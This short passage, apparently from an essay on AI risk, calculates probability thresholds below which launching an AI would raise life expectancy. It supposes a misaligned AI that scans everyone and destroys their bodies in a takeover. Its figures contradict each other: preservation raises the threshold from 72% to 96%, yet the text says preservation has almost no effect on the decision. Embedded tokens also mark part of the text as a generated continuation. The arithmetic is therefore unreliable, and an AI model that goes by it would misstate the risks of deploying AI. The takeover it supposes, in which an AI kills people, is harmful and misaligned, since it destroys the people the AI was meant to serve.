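The threshold of 72% also assumes that nobody killed by an AI is ever restored. Suppose instead that a misaligned AI scanned everyone before destroying their bodies, and that each record had the same 25% chance of later being run for 1,400 good years. Launching would then increase life expectancy as long as *x* was below 96%. Preservation would have almost no effect on the decision, because people would have the same chance of restoration whether they died of old age or in a takeover. For someone who cares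 only about her own future and thinks that a restored mind would be a stranger, the threshold is 97% whether or not minds are preserved.
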